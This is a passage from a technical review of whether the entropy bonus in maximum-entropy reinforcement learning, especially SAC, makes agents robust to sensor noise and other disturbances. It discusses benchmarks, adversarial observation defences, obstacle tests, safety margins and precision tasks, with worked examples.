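Their explanation is that a distributional critic can limit the size of the training updates. An ordinary critic minimises a squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the gap between the prediction and its target, so a corrupted reading can make the gradient arbitrarily large. The distributional critic sorts returns into a fixed number of bins and predicts a probability for each. This keeps the gradient with respect to the input features below a fixed limit if the network's weights are bounded.

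Both versions keep SAC's entropy bonus, so the bonus did not prevent ordinary SAC from failing on Ant. This result is about learning from corrupted readings, though. A SAC agent that had learned to walk with accurate sensors might cope much better with the same errors.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which researchers can disturb observations, actions, rewards or the environment. It tests PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with Gaussian observation noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.15. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially if it had trained without noise. This agrees with Li and Rodić rather than with the cart-pole results. SAC's performance also fell, but the paper shows this only in a plot and does not vary the temperature.

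*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-examines the benchmark's PPO results. Observation noise caused high losses at both levels, while action noise caused smaller losses that grew more between the two levels. The paper concludes that researchers should name the disturbances they tested, because robustness to one does not ensure robustness to another.

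*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent figures on SAC and PPO. It focuses on deliberate manipulation but also includes tests with random errors, drawn uniformly up to a limit.

| Task | Limit on error | SAC, accurate | SAC, random errors | PPO, accurate | PPO, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
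| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 10,985 | 6,411 | 5,917 | 5,674 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,199 | 3,213 | 3,018 | 3,122 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,866 | 5,601 | 3,895 | 3,953 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,583 | 996 | 5,628 | 5,586 |

On HalfCheetah, noisy sensors cut SAC's reward by 42% and PPO's by 4%, but SAC still scored higher than PPO with the noise. On Ant, SAC's reward collapsed, and a much higher starting score can't explain this because the two agents had fairly similar scores without noise.

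Ant has 111 sensor readings, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots, so noise can affect its actions through many more inputs. PPO's performance barely dropped with the same 111 readings, but it also trained for more than three times as many steps. Nakanishi and colleagues used versions of PPO with memory where the published code provided them, which may also have helped. They ran each test over twenty episodes on one trained agent, the median of several, so another SAC agent might do better or worse on Ant.

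It is possible to make SAC more resistant by adding something other than entropy. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for producing consistent movements over a whole run. Part of their extra reward is

β [log q(a | history) − log π(a | s)],

where q is a model that predicts the next action from what has happened so far and β is a weight. Averaged over the policy's actions, this is a relative-entropy penalty for departing from the prediction. The agent therefore tends towards regular, repeating gaits, a little like the open-loop controller's, and a single wrong reading has less influence on what it does next.

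You et al. report that their agents resisted observation noise better than ordinary SAC and related methods. Because these agents keep SAC's entropy bonus, the improvement comes from the added objective. Some of the benefit may come from that objective's second term, which rewards predictable internal representations of the state.

### Worst-case manipulation and what defences add

An adversary who chooses the sensor errors can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Nakanishi and colleagues tested each agent against several kinds of adversary, some of which had learned by trial and error to reduce the agent's reward. The table gives each agent's lowest average score against any of these adversaries.

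| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with a smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC trained against a learned adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

Undefended SAC kept most of its reward on Hopper and lost nearly all of it on the other three tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues remark that SAC and its variants tend to be robust on Hopper and Walker2d, and they mention Eysenbach and Levine's theory. Their results for undefended SAC support this remark only on Hopper. On Walker2d, undefended SAC's worst score was below PPO's.

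The smoothness penalty, motivated by Huan Zhang and colleagues' value-loss bound, worked best on Walker2d, where it barely reduced performance without noise. But smooth actions aren't always enough. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. In fog, the agent should take the wide bridge, which requires changing its plan as well as reacting more gently.

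Training against a learned adversary can teach such plans. However, the agent and the adversary must take turns learning, which raised the training on HalfCheetah from one million steps to six million. The researchers' own method, VALT, avoids the extra steps by using the agent's critic to work out which readings would do most harm. In VALT-SOFT, the simulated adversary replaces the true state s with a reading o with probability

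ν(o|s) = p(o|s) exp(−V(s, o)/τ) / Z.

Here p is uniform over the allowed readings, and V(s, o) is the value, in the true state s, of the actions the agent would take after seeing o. This is the Gibbs formula with the sign reversed, so more harmful readings are more likely. A high τ gives almost random errors, and a low τ gives nearly the worst case. VALT-EPS uses a simpler mixture of the worst reading and uniformly random ones.

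How much a defence lowers the score with accurate sensors depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had the best worst-case score, but with accurate sensors it scored 6,027 to ordinary SAC's 10,985. Under random errors it scored 5,900, still below SAC's 6,411, so SAC would be the better choice if ordinary sensor noise were the only concern. On Ant, VALT-SOFT scored slightly higher than SAC with accurate sensors, and under random errors it scored 6,552 to SAC's 996.

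On Ant, training VALT-SOFT only on manipulated readings made the agent too pessimistic to learn properly. An even mix of true and manipulated readings generally worked well. The scores in the table are only upper limits on each agent's worst-case score, since a stronger adversary might reduce them further.

Gu and colleagues used a large language model as the adversary. It received the task, the current readings and the reward, and returned altered readings. These hurt PPO's performance on Ant more than random noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. That noise is always positive, so it acts partly as a constant offset.

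### Which comparisons isolate entropy

Of these experiments, only the one by Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues varied the entropy bonus alone, and it used the bonus only for the first quarter of training. Raffin and colleagues, Glossop and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues compared different algorithms, as did Nakanishi and colleagues when they compared SAC with PPO. Their results count against the idea that an entropy bonus is enough to make an agent resistant to sensor noise, at least at the temperatures SAC normally uses. They don't show that the bonus makes agents more fragile, because SAC might have done worse without it.

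The SAC agents in these comparisons all have the entropy bonus and differ in other ways, such as the critic, the training data or a penalty on abrupt changes in action. On Ant with noisy sensors, an agent without these changes could hardly walk, while one with them lost 2% of its reward. Any protection from the entropy bonus itself was too small in ordinary SAC to match the effect of these changes.

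Researchers could test this directly with fairly little compute. They could train SAC at several fixed temperatures on these four robots, add noise scaled to each sensor, and report scores with and without the noise for both sampled and mean actions. Ant would be the most informative robot to start with, because ordinary SAC has so much room to improve on it.

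## Experiments that disturb actions and surroundings instead of observations

Much of the experimental evidence for MaxEnt robustness comes from tests that do not disturb observations. Researchers have added walls, moved objects, disabled joints and added noise to motor commands, and agents trained at high temperatures often coped better than agents trained at low ones. These agents may also tolerate sensor noise, because misreading the state leads to wrong actions and they have learned to tolerate their own random actions. This argument is reasonable for small errors that change at every step, but it fails for lasting errors, large errors and policies whose actions change sharply with small changes in sensor readings.

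### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Eysenbach and Levine supply half of the argument. They write that MaxEnt policies inject noise into their actions during training and so prepare for disturbances later. The other half is a short calculation. Write μ(s) for the robot's mean action in state s. If the sensor reports s + ε, the action is wrong by

μ(s + ε) − μ(s) ≈ μ′(s) ε,

where μ′(s) is the policy's slope, meaning how much the action changes per unit change in the reading. The approximation is good if the slope hardly changes between s and s + ε.

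In the linear corridor problem, the slope has size K everywhere, so the formula is exact. A sensor error with standard deviation σ gives the robot the same distribution of paths as a wheel error with standard deviation Kσ. If the robot's random steering in training had a standard deviation of at least Kσ, it was already trained to recover from such errors.

The slope depends on the policy, however, so a test with action noise can rank two policies differently from a test with sensor noise. Suppose a gentle policy has a slope of 1 and withstands action errors of up to 0.2, while a steep policy has a slope of 4 and withstands action errors of up to 0.4. The steep policy withstands twice as much error as the gentle one when the wheels are faulty, but only half as much when the sensor is faulty (0.1 compared with 0.2).

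The corridor robot has this conflict. The table shows how far it strays from the centre line for three values of K, first with independent errors of variance 1 at each step, and then with a sensor that always reads one unit too high.

| Gain K | Variance of position, wheel errors | Variance of position, sensor errors | Average offset, constant sensor bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 1 |
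| 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

If training helped the robot recover from its own random steering by raising K, the robot would therefore perform worse with a noisy sensor.

The last column shows that a constant bias affects the robot differently from random noise. The robot steers until the reading is zero, so it settles one unit from the centre line at any of these gains. Random actions don't prepare it for this because their effects average out over time, while a biased sensor keeps pushing it in the same direction.

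The argument also fails for steep policies. When a policy switches abruptly between opposite actions, as the unconstrained pendulum controller did, its slope does not indicate the size of the mistake.

Large sensor errors can also take the robot to states from which it never learned to recover. SAC's usual entropy target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 for actions between −1 and 1. Training therefore covers the effects of sensor errors of about 0.09 when the policy's slope is 1, but only about 0.009 when the slope is 10.

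Even this comparison is generous, because a MaxEnt policy doesn't spread its randomness evenly. Eysenbach and Levine trained an agent to cross a two-dimensional map with penalized regions near the start. Its actions had low entropy while it passed those regions and became more random afterwards, where mistakes carried little penalty. When they put an L-shaped obstacle on the map, the agent often found a way around, while an ordinarily trained agent always collided. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the ordinary agent's actions could also get it past the obstacle, but not without sending it into the penalized regions.

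This adaptability helps a MaxEnt agent perform its task, but it weakens the link to sensor noise, because a faulty sensor doesn't become more accurate near danger. The agent has the least practice with wrong actions where a misreading would do the most harm.

### New obstacles and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine's other tests used simulated robot arms. In the first, an arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. The researchers then put a barrier in the way. The MaxEnt agent had learned to push the puck along many routes, and it often got around the barrier. The ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier.

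In the main text, SAC is the MaxEnt algorithm and TD3 is the ordinary one. But according to the appendix, the ordinary agent in this test came from the same SAC program, with a temperature of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. This makes the comparison more informative, because only the temperature differs.

They also tested agents trained at several temperatures by moving the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the agents did well when nothing disturbed the puck, but only those trained at the highest temperature withstood the larger displacements. The displacement changes the true state, and the agent observes the new position accurately. The agent therefore has to recover from an unusual state, as it might after a sensor error, but it doesn't have to act on false information.

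In a peg-insertion task, an algorithm searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. With small shifts, both agents succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the MaxEnt agent still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. An episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in the hole, so an agent that varied its movements could keep trying.

One of the tests did involve a sensor error. In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine say they moved a box with a button that the arm has to press. According to the appendix, they did this by altering the observations so that the button appeared to be in a different place. The MaxEnt agent coped with this constant sensor bias better than the ordinary agent.

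The variety of the agent's movements can explain that result, though the slope argument can't. Suppose a button is 2 centimetres wide and appears 2 centimetres from its true position. A deterministic arm aims at the same wrong spot every time and always misses. An arm whose aim varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres hits the button on 24% of its attempts, and at least once in ten independent attempts 94% of the time. With an accurate sensor, the varying arm hits on only 38% of its attempts, while the deterministic arm never misses. The robot with a persistent camera fault at the two junctions benefits from variety in the same way, and in both cases the benefit depends on getting another try.

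The button test used only ten episodes per measurement and a temperature of 10, a thousand times that of the barrier test. It shows that random actions can help against a lasting bias in a forgiving task, but it provides little evidence about noise that changes at every step.

Eysenbach and Levine also changed the masses of simulated walking robots and compared MaxEnt agents with two methods that train against an adversary. Over five training runs, agents with a large entropy coefficient did at least about as well as those methods. Because SAC is newer than the algorithm behind the adversarial methods, they checked whether giving those methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration would close the gap. These changes mostly made little difference, though with larger networks one adversarial method did best on Hopper when the robot was much heavier. The results are useful evidence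 that entropy affects robustness to changed dynamics, but they don't test robustness to observation noise.

### Keeping away from danger

An entropy bonus can also make a robot stay further from danger, which leaves more room for errors of any kind. *Viability of Future Actions* shows this in a grid world with a cliff. Next to the cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most log 3 (1.10) instead of log 4 (1.39). A higher temperature makes the agent stay further from the cliff, even though each extra step reduces the reward by one point.

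A short argument shows that the temperature controls a trade-off. Let G₁ and S₁ be the expected return and total entropy of the best policy at a low temperature α, and G₂ and S₂ those of the best policy at a higher temperature β. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

G₁ + αS₁ ≥ G₂ + αS₂

G₂ + βS₂ ≥ G₁ + βS₁.

Adding the two lines gives (β − α)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so the higher temperature never lowers the total entropy. Substituting S₂ ≥ S₁ into the first line gives G₁ ≥ G₂, so the higher temperature never raises the return. These results apply to exactly optimal policies. A neural network trained at a higher temperature can still get a higher return if the extra exploration helps it learn.

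A designer usually can't list the unsafe actions in advance and has to penalise failure instead. The paper proves that a large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe, although the policy still takes unsafe actions with small probability. The penalty has to grow with the temperature. In the version of the grid where an agent that falls keeps collecting entropy at the bottom, a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

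The researchers then trained SAC at fixed temperatures on two simulated robots. One was a pendulum that started upright and earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold without falling. The other was the one-legged Hopper. Training had no external disturbance. In the tests, the robots always took their most likely action, and at each step the researchers added a random error drawn uniformly from a range around zero. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.

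| Temperature | Pendulum, error up to 1 | Pendulum, error up to 2 | Hopper, no error | Hopper, error up to 0.5 | Hopper, error up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum's commands range from −2 to 2 and the Hopper's from −1 to 1, so the largest of these errors are as big as the strongest commands. The benefit is large, and it can't come from randomness at run time, because the robots didn't sample their actions.

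The pendulum's behaviour explains the result. At low temperatures it leaned close to the angle past which it could not recover, so a small push was enough to topple it. At higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright. That margin should also help when the angle sensor is faulty. A sensor with a constant bias, for example, would make the pendulum balance a few degrees off target, which is safe only if it has a few degrees to spare. In this task, the margin is a stronger reason to expect a benefit under sensor noise than the slope argument, but the tests disturbed only the actions. Adding noise to the angle readings of the same trained policies would show whether the benefit occurs.

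Raising the temperature to gain this margin also lowered returns and made the Hopper move more slowly. At high temperatures, some of the Hoppers learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. This counts as a success in the table because a robot that stands still rarely falls. The Hopper's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points at a temperature of 1.0 and the largest error.

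The researchers advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues lowered it in their sensor-noise experiment, so their agents may have lost part of this effect before the tests began. Their tasks also had no failure region to avoid.

### Scattered obstacles and a single wall

The kind of disturbance matters as much as its size. Ashlag and colleagues compared a policy-entropy bonus with their state-entropy bonus, which rewards agents for visiting many states. For each bonus, they used the largest coefficient that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. They trained each kind of agent 25 times and tested every policy on 200 episodes.

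The agents learned to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid from one corner to the opposite one. The researchers then changed the grid in three ways.

| Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven single blocks in random places | Both bonuses helped, and policy entropy was slightly ahead |
| One wall, six squares long | State entropy did far better than policy entropy or no bonus |
| Goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more |

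They explain that policy entropy usually adds small variations to a single main route. An agent can sidestep one block by chance, but getting around a long wall takes many unusual moves in a row. If an agent needs six sideways moves in a row and chooses each with probability 0.2, it succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts. An agent trained to use several different routes may already have one that avoids the wall.

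Ashlag and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated arm that pushes a puck, in a test modelled on Eysenbach and Levine's. With a barrier between the puck and the goal, agents with only a policy-entropy bonus failed in most attempts, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's MaxEnt agent often got around the barrier in the original test. The two barriers were in different places, and Eysenbach and Levine used SAC, whose bonus counts future entropy, while Ashlag and colleagues used PPO, whose usual entropy term doesn't. The 5% limit on lost performance may also have kept the entropy coefficient below the level at which Eysenbach and Levine saw a benefit.

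A further test separates the effect of random actions from that of varied routes. The state-entropy agents had also been trained with some policy entropy, because their training was unstable without it. Ashlag and colleagues took one of these policies and trained it for another two million steps with the state-entropy bonus alone. Its actions became much less random, but it still visited a wide range of states and coped with the barrier almost as well as before. In this task, then, the protection came mainly from having learned several routes.

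Sensor noise drawn anew at each step resembles the scattered blocks more than the wall, since it causes many small deviations that the agent can correct one at a time. If this comparison holds, the results favour policy entropy for resisting such noise. The comparison is loose, however, because a block stays in place and the agent observes it accurately, while sensor noise corrupts the observations the agent needs to make its corrections.

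### Replanning while the robot moves

*Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) combines MaxEnt training with planning at run time. During training, the system learns a policy, a critic and a model of the environment. While the robot operates, the system starts from the actions the policy suggests and searches for a better plan by simulating the next few steps with the model. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus an entropy bonus, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. Control engineers call this method rollout or model predictive control.

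In one test, policies learned to move a ball across an open simulated maze, then had to do so with three blocks between the start and the goal. A policy trained without the entropy bonus got stuck at the blocks every time. With a well-chosen entropy weight, the MaxEnt policy reached the goal more often, but it did much worse than before in the open maze. The combined method lost little reward in the open maze and coped better with the blocks.

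The researchers chose the entropy weight by testing policies in the maze with the blocks. For their simulated walking and running robots, they also searched for the best planning settings separately for each disturbance. These results therefore show how well the method can do when an engineer can tune it on the disturbance, not how well it would handle an unexpected one.

The walking and running tests changed the lengths of body parts, increased the damping in the joints or disabled one joint at a time. Policies trained with the bonus generally did better than those trained without it, and replanning improved both. But when the researchers disabled the back hip of the running robot, the MaxEnt policy got stuck at the start of every episode and did worse than the policy trained without the bonus. With some other disabled joints, even the combined method did slightly worse than the ordinary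 policy. Bok and colleagues attribute such cases to tasks that need precise control or to disturbances that change the task only slightly.

They compared the method with domain randomisation, in which an agent trains in many randomly altered simulations. Domain randomisation did best when the body parts or damping changed, and the combined method did best with disabled joints. If an engineer can simulate the expected fault, training the agent on it remains a strong alternative, as it often was for sensor noise.

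Finally, Bok and colleagues moved their controllers from simulation to a real Franka Panda robot arm, which had to reach randomly chosen points. Over 20 runs, the combined method ended on average 11.7% closer to the target than the MaxEnt policy alone. Replanning without an entropy bonus in the plans produced much of this gain, and adding the bonus reduced the distance further.

None of the policies trained without the entropy bonus produced actions stable and safe enough to run on the arm. The researchers suspect that those policies explored too little during training, so the result may show only that the bonus helped policies learn the task. A real arm also differs from its simulation in friction, delays, motor response and sensors, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

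### Tasks that need precise actions

Ruipeng Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite problem, where the entropy bonus leads an agent away from good behaviour. They trained SAC at a temperature of 0.2 and PPO without the bonus, five times each, on six simulated tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking with a small four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting around a wall, where PPO settled too early on a poor solution.

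SAC quickly learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified controls, but failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors. PPO succeeded at this harder version. Letting SAC adjust its own temperature improved its results on some of the difficult tasks, but it still didn't overtake PPO.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so the researchers looked for direct evidence that entropy was responsible. They trained a second critic alongside SAC's usual one, using the same data but no entropy term. In one situation where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the usual critic gave high values to a broad range of actions, including the one SAC chose, which took the vehicle further off course. The critic without entropy favoured a small range of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO had learned to do.

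They then changed SAC to use the critic without entropy whenever the two disagreed strongly. The modified agent steered the vehicle back to its path and kept the quadrotor in the air. Since the change affected only how entropy entered the values, this result supports their explanation much better than the comparison with PPO does. They don't recommend the modification as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across a large range of actions is too difficult in larger problems.

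### When avoiding the precise action is the right choice

A small example by Zhang and colleagues shows how entropy can outweigh reward. An agent chooses between a good state and a bad state, then takes an action between −1 and 1. In the good state, any action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose an action near zero.

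The soft value of a state is α log Z, with an integral over actions in place of the sum. At α = 1, and ignoring the discount factor, the values are

good state: log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

bad state: log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31.

A MaxEnt agent prefers the bad state because it has the higher soft value. In the good state, the agent can spread its actions over only a tenth of the range, which lowers its entropy by log 10, or about 2.30. This loss is larger than the 2 points of reward it gains. The preference reverses when α × 2.30 is less than 2, at temperatures below about 0.87.

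An exact Gibbs policy would choose the bad state only 57% of the time, because the soft values are close. SAC did worse because its Gaussian can't cover both halves of the action range evenly without differing from the Gibbs policy's shape elsewhere, and it settled on the half that leads to the bad state. Almost all of SAC's runs ended with −1, while PPO learned to go to the good state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a designer can add states of this kind to any task with continuous actions and make the MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst possible policy, without changing the true best policy.

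Noise can turn the agent's mistake into the right choice. Suppose that an agent in the good state aims at zero, but an error makes it miss the safe range with probability q. Its expected reward is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−20) = 1 − 21q.

This is lower than −1 if q is greater than 2/21, or about 9.5%.

| Chance of missing | Reward, good state | Reward, bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −1 |
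| 9.5% | About −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −3.20 | −1 |

The agent in the bad state has no excess loss at any noise level, but it is still the worse agent until noise passes 9.5%, when it becomes the better one.

The slope formula converts this threshold into a sensor error. A Gaussian action error with a standard deviation of 0.06 makes the agent miss 9.5% of the time. If the policy's slope is 2, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 produces an action error of that size.

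That figure applies to an agent that aims at the middle of the safe range. A MaxEnt agent that samples its actions in the good state spreads them almost evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, so many of them are already close to the edge. This randomness leaves little room for additional error, and the agent reaches the 9.5% threshold when that error has a standard deviation of only 0.024. Training with random actions therefore makes this agent less tolerant of misreadings, unless it switches to its mean action at deployment.

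The temperature also contains no information about the sensor. Because the agent trained without the errors, it prefers the bad state at α = 1 and the good state at α = 0.5, whether the chance of missing is zero or 20%. An agent trained with the errors and no entropy bonus would learn from its misses which state is better.
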